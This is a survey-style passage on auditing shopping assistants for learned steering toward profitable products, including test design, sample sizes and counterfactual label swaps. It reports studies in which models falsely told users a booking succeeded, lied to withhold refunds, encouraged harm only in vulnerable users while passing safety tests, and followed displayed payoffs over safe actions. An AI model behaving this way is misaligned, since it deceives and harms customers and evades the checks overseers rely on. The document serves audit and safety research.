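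The test conditions would also hide a modest effect. During testing, the agent's system prompt said that card refunds counted against its record and that it should avoid them by any available means. The prompt never mentioned lying, but it still instructed the agent to favour the firm, and the model lied in half the conversations even before any business training. To show that steering was learned, a test would have to find it without such a prompt.

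These results do not contradict El and Zou's. The interval allows a 10-point rise, so it cannot rule out the rises of about one point or less in the sales experiment. The two studies also measure different behaviors, since exaggerating a watch case in a sales pitch is very different from refusing to return money the customer is owed.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes the presence of an incentive, meaning that some behaviour would raise the reward, from its pursuit, meaning that the model learns the behaviour. A model may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity, because training was too short, or by chance. The paper therefore uses environments simple enough that researchers can be confident a model will learn the behaviour if the training method makes it possible. KnownLieBench is much more complicated, so its null results leave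 open whether the model resisted the incentive or had too little training to act on it.

Reinforcement learning can substantially reduce deception when the reward directly penalizes it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied conversations that included a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. They measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the facts, which can catch misleading omissions as well as false statements. A model trained with a reward against deception showed 77.6% less deception than other instruction-tuned models. That reward is a much more direct signal about deception than a record of who bought what.

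Measuring only how often a model lies can also miss a change in how well its lies work. In KnownLieBench conversations with no incentive to lie, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after fine-tuning on conversations selected as deceptive. It also rose to 76% after fine-tuning on conversations selected as honest, so selecting for deception does not explain the increase.

### Harm that only some users see

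Research on approval came before these experiments on sales. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users and was then trained to give more of the kinds of reply they had liked. Training continued until approval levelled off. The researchers found similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

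One of the four settings was a booking service. The assistant tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant reported the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea. Nobody had set out to reward lying, but lies got better ratings than the truth because users couldn't see the error.

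The most important result for auditors comes from conversations in which simulated users discussed personal problems. The researchers made only 2% of the users responsive to harmful encouragement and gave the model a short description of each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the responsive users and to give appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible, so it could learn to recognise them from other cues.

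A similar pattern in the router shop would be hard to find by averaging over all customers. Suppose the assistant recommends H to all of the 2% of customers who are easily persuaded and splits its recommendations evenly for the rest. H's overall share would be 51%. In a test of 1,000 requests, chance alone typically moves a 50% share by about 1.6 points, so 51% would look like an even split. A tester would have to examine the easily persuaded customers separately, and might not know which trait identifies them.

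Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. The added examples improved scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model went from openly lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

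Standard tests of flattery and toxic language also missed much of the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. A retailer's assistant could therefore give a plausible explanation of why H suits each customer and still be biased.

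Because the users were simulated, the results support only limited conclusions about real shops. In one setting, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the conversation highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, that found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks. Later work, including El and Zou's, tested rewards closer to a firm's income.

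### When the model can see what pays

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) placed models in MoneyWorld, a sandbox of workplace situations where the reward is displayed to the agent, like a salesperson's commission screen. After reinforcement learning, the models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of their assigned task in kinds of work they had not trained on. When the researchers changed which action the display rewarded, the models switched to that action, whereas policies that never saw the display stayed honest.

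The effect extended to safety. Before training, one model always took the safe action. After training only on harmless money tasks, it took an unsafe action whenever the display showed a payment for it, and returned to the safe action when the researchers hid the display. This result held across several model sizes and families.

Figures for these experiments come from an AI-written podcast about the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), and need more caution than figures from the paper itself. According to the podcast, models trained with the display followed it in 97% to 100% of new cases, and in about 10% when the researchers hid it. The training tasks covered areas such as tutoring, sales and customer support, and the safety tests covered others, such as hiring and healthcare triage. In one healthcare case, the trained model marked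 a patient's file as low priority to clear a queue, while the original model had sent it for review.

The podcast also gives reasons to discount the highest numbers. They come from a training method that scored every action, including those the model had not chosen. When training rewarded only the chosen action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the models followed the display in roughly 77% to 83% of new non-safety cases. One test kept the usual reward for the safe action and gave about three times as much for the unsafe one, but it used only three training runs. A smaller Qwen model showed no effect until the researchers changed a setting to make it try more varied actions.

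Models stayed honest when they never saw the payoff, but the sizes of the payoffs explain much of that honesty. According to the podcast, the action matching the display had a payoff of about 14, the honest action about 4, and a blind guess among the other actions less than 3 on average. The matching action changed from case to case, so a model that could not see the display did best by being honest. The result is therefore less reassuring than it might seem for a retailer that keeps margins out of its data.

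In the router shop, the profitable choice is the same in every conversation because H keeps its brand and its 30% margin. If one recognisable kind of action in MoneyWorld had paid 14 in half the cases and nothing in the rest, it would have averaged 7. Even without any display, a model could then have earned more by always choosing that action than by being honest.

In another version of MoneyWorld, which comes close to this, the wording of the options revealed which one paid, so the display added no information. The podcast reports that models favored the options that paid whether they trained with a real display, a random one or none, and that the average quality of their choices fell from about 8.5 to 3. If that account is right, hiding a payoff protects users only when nothing else the model sees predicts it. In the router shop, brand and warranty can both predict margin.

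The version with changing payoffs suggests a model may behave badly with the display even if it behaves well without it. If a retailer's assistant can see sales targets or commission rates when it talks to customers, a test that omits this information could miss the steering altogether.

### How far the designs can carry the conclusion

The four studies differ in what they rewarded, how long they trained their models, and who stood in for the customer. These differences affect how well each result applies to a shop.

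| Study | What earned reward | Training | Who played the user | Who scored the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A good rating | Repeated rounds until approval levelled off | Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o-mini | Mostly GPT-4o-mini |
| El and Zou | Writing the pitch most customers preferred | One pass over 1,024 products | GPT-4o-mini, with one human check | GPT-4o |
| Che and Wu | Money attached to an action | Light fine-tuning on single decisions | Nobody, since payoffs were fixed | Quality values built into the sandbox |
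| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | The outcome the firm preferred | 50 steps in the online experiment | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |

Reward size is easiest to compare for MoneyWorld, where following the display earned about three and a half times as much reward as honesty, close to the ratio between the profits on H and L. A shop that trains a model only on completed purchases gives it a much weaker signal, so large effects in MoneyWorld are weak evidence of how strongly a model would respond to ordinary sales records.

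More training probably helps a model find whatever earns reward, and the studies with the clearest harm trained their models for longer. Williams and colleagues trained until approval stopped rising, while the online business experiment stopped at 50 steps. But the studies also used different tasks and rewards, so we can't conclude that longer training caused the clearer harm.

Simulated customers judge a pitch only by its text, whereas a real buyer can open the box and find that a watch case advertised as silicone isn't. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims, which would make sales a better training signal than their experiment suggests. A shop gets that benefit only if its training data include returns and complaints.

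Model judges also make errors. When El and Zou checked the misrepresentation judge against human labels, the two agreed on 18 of 20 pitches. That is decent agreement, but 20 pitches are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. Where the judge flagged about 2% of all pitches, false alarms at that rate could account for much of what it flagged. KnownLieBench had a stronger check, in which two people labelled 60 conversations. Its judge agreed with their final labels about 93% of the time, although they rejected 9% of the lies it reported.

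Most of the detailed results also come from models with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. The 18 models that KnownLieBench tested without extra training differed in how often they lied when given an incentive to deny customers what they were owed. GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. A retailer cannot assume that its own model would respond to sales training as a small Llama model did.

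### The experiment that is still missing

None of these four studies trained a language model on real historical sales logs with the margin hidden. El and Zou used real product descriptions but simulated the buyers. The others rewarded approval, money or the firm's preferred outcome, and their simulations had no history of page layouts and staff pitches favouring one product, as the router shop had for H. No study offered the model two equally good products that differed only in how much the seller earned from them.

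The case for learned steering in language models therefore combines research on recommenders, which shows that past exposure can distort what a system learns from sales, with the experiments here, which show that rewards can change how language models treat users. It is reasonable to expect the two effects to combine, but *Moloch's Bargain* does not prove that sales records make an assistant favour profitable products, because it did not test this.

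Researchers could run a small version with an open model and the router shop's records. They would fine-tune one copy on the original sales, and another on sales from a trial that showed each router equally often and kept staff pitches the same. They would keep the margins in a separate file, out of the training data. If the first copy recommended H much more often than the second across repeated training runs, the original records would be the likely cause. They would also train a third copy with an explicit reward for profit. If even that copy did not favour H, the training or the test would be too weak to show that the other two were free of steering.

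## Deciding what to measure before testing

Two versions of the router assistant can be compared by the share of their answers that recommend H. That share is not enough to determine why the assistant recommends H or whether customers are worse off, so each of those questions needs its own measure.

### The steering effect and the user's loss

The steering effect is the change in the chance of recommending H that the operator's greater gain causes, with the value to the user held fixed:

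$$E = P(\text{recommends H} \mid \text{H earns more}) - P(\text{recommends H} \mid \text{H and L earn the same})$$

The user's loss is the value of the best option to the user minus the value of the option the assistant recommends:

$$\text{loss} = v(\text{best option}) - v(\text{recommended option})$$

Suppose the assistant recommends H in 80% of its answers and would recommend it in 50% if the margins were equal. The steering effect is then 30 percentage points. The user's loss is zero because the routers are equally good. If 100 customers follow the advice, the retailer earns an extra $660 and the maker of L loses 30 sales.

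Suppose that H has a shorter range, so a customer with a large house who buys it must spend another $80 on an extender. The assistant never asks about house size. It recommends H to 50% of these customers and would recommend it to 48% if the margins were equal. The steering effect is 2 percentage points, but the loss averages $40 per customer. Steering accounts for $1.60 of that, and the other $38.40 comes from not asking about house size. A tester who measured only the loss would wrongly blame steering for nearly all of it, and would see nothing wrong in the case of the equal routers. Some legal rules concern having a conflict of interest and others concern acting on it, so an examiner may need both figures.

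The tester also has to decide what counts as a recommendation, since an assistant may name both routers. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, which checked whether models that write software prefer their own developer's cloud services. If a program used $k$ providers, they gave each one a score of $1/k$. By that rule, an answer naming both routers would count as half a recommendation for each. A tester who thinks customers mostly buy the first product named could count only that one. In either case, the tester should choose the rule before seeing any answers.

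### What it means for the operator's gain to cause a recommendation

The definition of the steering effect can be read in two ways. Under the input reading, the tester changes what the model sees today, for example by swapping the margins in a product file, and checks whether the answer changes. Under the training reading, the effect depends on what the model would recommend if margins had been different when the shop made the sales records.

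The router assistant passes a test based on the input reading. It never sees margins, so swapping them in the retailer's accounts changes neither its input nor its behaviour. But it fails badly on the training reading. If L had been the 30% router in the year of the records, the shop would have shown L to 8,000 visitors and H to 2,000. Recorded sales of L would then have been four times those of H, and an assistant that recommends routers in proportion to recorded sales would recommend H 20% of the time instead of 80%.

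*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar distinction to work out which systems pursue goals, separating changes made before a system settles on its behaviour from changes made afterwards. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different one. Likewise, most models trained by reinforcement learning would adapt to a change only if someone retrained them. The paper concludes that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system. For learned steering, that process includes the old page layouts.

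The input reading is still useful because it would detect the models that Che and Wu trained, which favored whichever action had the displayed payoff attached. A tester can also change a proxy that is in the model's input, such as the brand. That would show that the assistant relies on brand, but not that profit gave the brand its advantage.

Under the training reading, testers have to state which alternative history they are measuring the steering effect against. In the router shop, the effect is 30 points compared with equal margins and 60 points compared with swapped margins. Prices, product quality and what customers want have to stay the same in the alternative history. The comparison should also use margins from the period of the training records. If H's margin fell below L's next year, the assistant would keep recommending H, even though it was now the less profitable router. A tester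 who compared the assistant's answers with current margins might then clear it.

### Profitable products may be better

A high share for H is weak evidence of steering if H is the better router, is better known or has a better product page. These confounders (other causes that vary with margin) can also hide steering. If L were clearly better, an even split would look neutral even though the assistant was favouring H.

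In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) accounted for such differences when they tested whether Amazon favours itself in its search results. They used about 445,000 daily observations from Amazon's German, French and UK sites to compare how visible a product was when Amazon was its default seller and when another firm was. After they controlled for price, sales rank, quality, delivery and seller rating, Amazon had a significant advantage in one of eight samples, 4.9% among best-sellers in France. Yet 78% of the 300 UK shoppers they surveyed believed Amazon favoured the products it supplied.

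Controls of this kind can hide the learned steering that a test is meant to detect. In the router shop, H has a better sales rank because the layout showed it four times as often. A tester who controlled for sales rank would attribute the assistant's preference to H's popularity and find no steering. Price and range are safer controls, since the layout did not affect them.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera also describe a test based on outcomes. If a platform's product needs a more prominent position to match a rival's sales, the platform is favouring it. This test would detect the favouring in the original router shop, where H and L each sold to 10% of the people who saw them even though H was more prominent. The test would be less reliable if staff had pitched H harder and raised its rate to 14%, because H would then seem to have earned its position.

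Research on language models as judges shows how much an uncontrolled test can overstate favouritism. Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better, and several studies found that models tend to choose their own. But a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an independent estimate of quality:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average of } \left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

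Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, $b$ is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and $\sigma$ converts a score difference into a probability of winning. A panel of three other models estimated quality. The panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to those of a Llama model 54.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so a rate slightly above 50% doesn't by itself show favouritism.

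Even this correction leaves a problem, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and measured the difference:

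$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's inferior answer})$$

Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. It also distinguished models that had looked alike. On one set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own inferior answers 41.4% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 43.5%. After the correction, self-preference was −2.3 points for Qwen and 22.9 for Gemma. Some models did favour their own answers, but the raw figures were a poor guide to which ones. The matching is imperfect because two inferior answers may not be equally bad.

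The same reasoning applies to routers. Suppose the assistant recommends H in 40 of 100 requests for which H is the wrong choice. In another 100 requests, a low-margin router is wrong to the same degree, and the assistant recommends it in 34. The assistant's favouritism toward H is then about 6 percentage points, and the other 34 recommendations of H are ordinary mistakes.

Models can favor a well-known brand even when quality is equal. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked four models to rank five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions. They changed the names on one page and kept its facts the same. On average, that page ranked 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is the top position. If H comes from an established brand and L from a new one, a general-purpose model may prefer H before the retailer has trained it on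 any sales data.

The quality of the writing mattered much less. Rewriting the page without changing its facts changed the ranking by about 0.02 positions. However, Monaco and colleagues did not let the rewrites add information. A retailer that publishes fuller specifications for its high-margin products gives the assistant more reasons to recommend them, so a tester should check that the pages for H and L cover the same facts.

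An audit with no control for quality can still show that a preference is stable. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models 207 questions about smartphones. Each model put Samsung in its top five recommendations at least 91% of the time. They compared some of their results with market data, but market share partly reflects past promotion, so it doesn't measure quality alone. The audit shows that the models consistently recommend the same brands, which could be a fault or sound advice.

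### Answers vary even when nothing has changed

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce H once and L the next time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The simplest check is a null test, in which the tester sends the full set of requests to the same assistant twice and compares the results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran such tests on models' willingness to turn down power and resources they did not need. With 180 questions, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

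Setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero would make the answers more consistent but could exaggerate a small preference. An assistant that recommends H 55% of the time might then recommend it every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise and recommends repeating the questions instead.

Wording and list order also affect answers. Kaplan asked each question in six different ways. Monaco and colleagues used ten orders that put each page in each position equally often. For two routers, it is enough to list H first in half the requests and L first in the other half.

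A less obvious setting is whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. The two were about equally likely to turn down resources they did not need when reasoning was on, but the model trained on mostly harmful advice was 30 percentage points less likely to do so when it was off. Retailers may turn reasoning off to save time and money, so a tester should use the setting customers get and, if possible, also test the other.

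### How many requests a test needs

The number of requests depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. To compare two conditions, called arms, in which the true shares for H are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number of independent requests in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when the shares are equal, and the power, $1-\beta$, is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Telling 50% from 55% then requires a sample size of $7.85 \times 0.4975 / 0.0025$, or about 1,560, in each group.

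| Share for H in one arm | Share for H in the other | Requests per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | about 39,200 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 65% | about 170 |

The formula applies to independent requests, and repeats of the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 52 prompts and sends each one 30 times, for a total of 1,560 requests. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the total must be divided by $1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$. That makes it equivalent to about 400 independent requests, enough to detect a difference of 10 points but not 5. Sending 520 prompts three times each would be equivalent to 1,300. Miller found that, on one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

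The analysis has to keep such groups together. Catal and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt, then drew whole prompts at random, with all five answers attached, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Sending the same prompts in both arms and analysing the difference for each prompt also helps, because a wording that favours H in both arms then largely cancels out. Repeating prompts is worthwhile up to a point. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

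### Testing many products at once

If a retailer tested 100 pairs of similar products at the 5% significance level, it would get about five false alarms even if the assistant favoured neither product in any pair. Two common corrections start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no steering. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and flags every result before the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, which suits a test that might support an accusation. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/100$ and flags the first $k$ results. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits a search for products to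 examine more closely.

Stricter significance thresholds require more data. At a significance level of 0.05/100, distinguishing a rate of 50% from 55% takes about 3,700 requests per arm. A tester can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, or by searching widely and then retesting the suspicious products with new prompts. The effect measured in the retest will often be smaller. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and suggested a drop of about 18 points in one of them, but the drop was 12 points on newly written questions. The overall score in that first run did not change, so averaging over all the behaviours would have hidden the drop.

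### Checking that the test can detect steering

A test may find nothing because it is too weak. The tester can check for this by running it on a positive control, a model already known to steer. For the router assistant, the retailer could fine-tune copies on artificial records in which H had 60%, 70% or 80% of the exposure and see which copies the test flags. An outside researcher could do the same with an open model. Telling a model in its prompt to favour H costs less than fine-tuning, but it may produce sales talk that is easier to detect than a learned preference.

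The control should also be about as strong as the steering the tester is worried about. With reasoning on, Kaplan's test easily detected the model trained entirely on harmful advice but missed the one whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice. A tester who had used only the first model as a control would have trusted the test too much.

When a test finds no significant difference, its report should give the largest effect that the data don't rule out. Kaplan does this with the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Suppose H gets 52% in one arm and 50% in the other, with 400 independent requests in each. The interval runs from −3.8 to +7.8 points, so the assistant could still be moving nearly 8 in every 100 customers toward H.

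## Changing the product and holding its merits fixed

A counterfactual audit changes one fact about the products on offer, keeps the rest fixed and compares the assistant's answers. Anyone who can send the assistant requests can run one, though the operator can make cleaner changes. On its own, the audit tests only the input reading of the steering effect, so it cannot show where the influence of a label such as the brand came from.

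### Setting up the swap

The tester starts with pairs of products that serve the customer equally well. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found such pairs in live search results for shopping, hotels and academic papers. They split each request into requirements and used a language model to judge which ones each result met. They hid web addresses and site names from the model, so it could not favour a site. They counted two results from different sites as a match if they met the same requirements. A retailer can match products more closely because it also has return rates and repair records.

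Next, the tester lists every visible feature that could carry information about margin. Suppose the listings for H and L differ in three ways that don't matter to a customer. The routers have different brands. The shop sells H itself, while a partner firm sells L through the shop's website on the same delivery and return terms. The shop's copywriters described H and the manufacturer described L, but both descriptions give the same facts. The tester can swap brand, seller and wording between the listings without making either router better or worse.

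Price tier and warranty need different treatment because customers care about them. If one router has a three-year warranty and the other has a one-year warranty, swapping the warranties moves a real benefit to the other router, and a loyal assistant's preference should shift toward that router. If the tester gives both routers the same warranty, any remaining preference must have another cause. To find out whether the assistant overvalues long warranties, the tester needs an outside estimate of their worth, such as the shop's price for two extra years of cover.

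A product's position in a list can create a large preference by itself. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows. All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, its preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so an operator should repeat an audit after each update. Alternating the order is enough for two routers, but for longer lists Song and colleagues rotated the results until every item had appeared once in every position.

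### One label at a time, then all together

Let A be the listing with H's specifications and B the listing with L's. The tester writes 400 requests and sends each five times: with the original labels, with only the brands exchanged, with only the sellers exchanged, with only the wording exchanged, and with all three exchanged. The listings stay in the same order across the five versions of a request. The tester then counts how often the assistant recommends A.

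Because each request serves as its own comparison, only the requests where the answer changed matter. If $n_-$ requests moved from A to B after a swap and $n_+$ moved from B to A, the change in A's share and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,n_+ + n_- - \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n}\,}$$

where $n$ is 400. Suppose that exchanging the brands moves 30 requests away from A and 26 toward it. A's share falls by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −4.7 to +2.7. The seller and wording swaps also give intervals that include zero. Exchanging all three labels moves 250 requests away from A and 14 toward it, a fall of 59 points with an interval from −64.5 to −53.5.

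The table compares these results with what four simple rules would produce.

| Share of recommendations for listing A | Original labels | Brand swapped | Seller swapped | Wording swapped | All three swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 80% | 79% | 81% | 78% | 21% |
| Only the brand matters | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Each label adds the same pull | 80% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 20% |
| Any two of the three labels decide | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
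| Something the tester did not swap decides | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The results fit the rule that any two of H's three labels are enough for the assistant to treat a product as H. After a single swap, A still has two of them, so the assistant treats it as H. A tester who stopped after the single swaps would have cleared an assistant with a very strong preference. Because the three labels always appeared together in the sales records, a model trained on those records could learn any of the three label rules and predict past sales equally well.

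If A keeps its 80% after the joint swap, as in the bottom row, the tester has either missed a proxy or overlooked a real advantage in A's specifications.

A tester can also assign all the labels at random, which produces eight combinations for three labels. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the brand decides the outcome whenever seller and wording point in different directions. That happens half the time, so the brand's average effect would be about 30 points instead of zero. Allouah and colleagues used a random design of this kind. They generated 500 versions of the page for each product category, with random positions and promotional tags and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. They then estimated how much each feature contributed by assuming that an agent chooses product $j$ with probability

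$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ adds up a weight for each of the product's features and a constant for the product itself. A sum of this kind would report three moderate effects for the routers and hide the fact that the labels work together. The tester can reveal this by adding terms for combinations of labels.

Song and colleagues ran the closest published version of the swap. They paired a result from a website that a model tended to prefer with a matched result from one it tended to avoid, then exchanged the web addresses and site names while keeping the rest of the text. They showed each pair in both orders. In shopping, models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the preferred site's name, depending on the model. For hotels, the effect ranged from 2.5 to 24 points and was not statistically significant for three of the 12 models.

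### How close the match should be

The strongest preference in this literature appeared among products that did not differ in quality. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three language models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same active ingredient, price, rating and number of reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The products' short, neutral descriptions also differed, but they are unlikely to explain a result with no exceptions across three models and two languages.

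Small advantages in rating or price were enough to offset that preference. When Chu and Hou compared the real brand with a single invented one, they estimated that the models would choose the invented brand half the time if it had a rating advantage of 0.075 stars or a 7.3% discount. The threshold differed between models. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet chose it 22% of the time.

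An assistant that recommends the same one of two equal products 100% of the time can therefore cause customers only a small loss. A tester can measure how strongly the labels affect the assistant's recommendations by gradually lowering L's price until the assistant recommends it half the time. If a $7 discount on a $100 router is enough, customers lose little by following the advice, but if it takes $40, the assistant is passing over much better deals.

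Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, argue against testing with products that are equally good or far apart in quality. A choice between equal products may be mostly random, and a capable model will spot a much better product, so a large gap hides any bias. In their shopping test, the inferior products each miss one of the customer's requirements. Repeating the requests weakens the objection to ties, because random choices average out. Chu and Hou's ties also exposed a preference that a modest gap in quality would have hidden. But a small gap better tests whether customers get worse products.

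Song and colleagues found that a model's preference between sites can outweigh the merits of the results. They compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model selected the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference between the sites, it selected the worse result 19% of the time, which is a fair estimate of how often it makes ordinary mistakes.

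### Familiar brands and profitable brands

No operator stood to gain from CeraVe in Chu and Hou's experiment, yet its result is more extreme than the router assistant's. The simplest explanation is that the models' training data mentioned CeraVe many times and never mentioned the invented names. Of the market signals examined in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), Google search interest best predicted how prominently models recommended a brand, which gives this explanation some support. The 59-point effect in the router audit could likewise come from H's fame and not at all from its margin.

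A model might also penalise unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou reject this explanation because small advantages overcame the preference, and because in a second test the real brand was harder to beat for USB cables than for batteries. Their evidence rules out a strong penalty, but a mild one would also decide between equal products and have no visible effect when the products differ. Such a penalty might affect Router L if its maker is new.

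Models also don't simply recommend the most famous brand. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared the brands that 102 models named with the ones they picked when asked for advice. The most common answer changed in 26 of 42 categories, from Nike to Brooks for running shoes, for example. In three families of open models, the preference for the recommended brands grew by 11 to 24 percentage points during training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training data contained almost no such recommendations. In one set of 260,000 pairs, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended the brand in question. Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models that judged which answers were better.

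An operator can partly separate the effect of fame from that of margin by choosing which pairs to test. Suppose it runs the joint swap on 40 pairs in which the better-known brand has the higher margin and 40 in which it has the lower one. If the better-known brand gains 20 points in both groups, the assistant is responding to fame. If it gains 35 points in the first group and 5 in the second, fame accounts for about 20 points and something correlated with margin for about 15. That other factor could be a reputation for quality, so a useful next step is to compare the assistant with models from companies that have no stake in the sale.

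Song and colleagues also showed that training can create a label preference. They invented pairs of seller names and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between a better and a worse product. The correct answer was always the better product, but one seller's name appeared on it in 80% of cases. After training, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that seller 70% to 75% of the time. When the name had appeared on the better product in half the training cases, they chose that seller about 50% of the time.

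This is close to the effect the router shop's records would have, except that the seller's name was correlated with quality in the experiment and with exposure in the shop. The experiment involved no money, so it supports only part of the case for learned steering, namely that a model can turn a correlation in its training choices into a preference that persists when products are equal.

### Swapping the company behind the model

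Other experiments have changed which company is involved instead of which product. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to put one of the names after each word. On OpenAI's public website, 98% of GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini. Through the developer API, 53% did, which was no different from chance.

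The developers' version lacked a system prompt identifying the model. When Lehr and colleagues added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, 94% of answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. The models' preferences among AI companies and their chief executives also followed the identity they were given. The line "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the rival, so merely mentioning the name does not explain the effect.

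These results show that an identity in the prompt can cause favouritism. They also count against a financial explanation, because GPT-4o earns nothing for Google when a prompt calls it Gemini. A retailer should therefore keep the real system prompt in place during the audit. If H were the shop's own brand, the operator could also run the test with another shop's name in the prompt. If the preference for H disappeared, it would have come from the assistant's stated identity. If it remained, that would be more consistent with the model having learned it from the sales records.

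*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for favouritism in answers to questions that users might plausibly ask. In one test, the user quoted a social media post doubting that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and asked how likely it was that any company would achieve it with language models by 2035. The post tagged one of six AI companies, which should have made no difference to the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged its maker, Google. OpenAI's models showed no overall bias.

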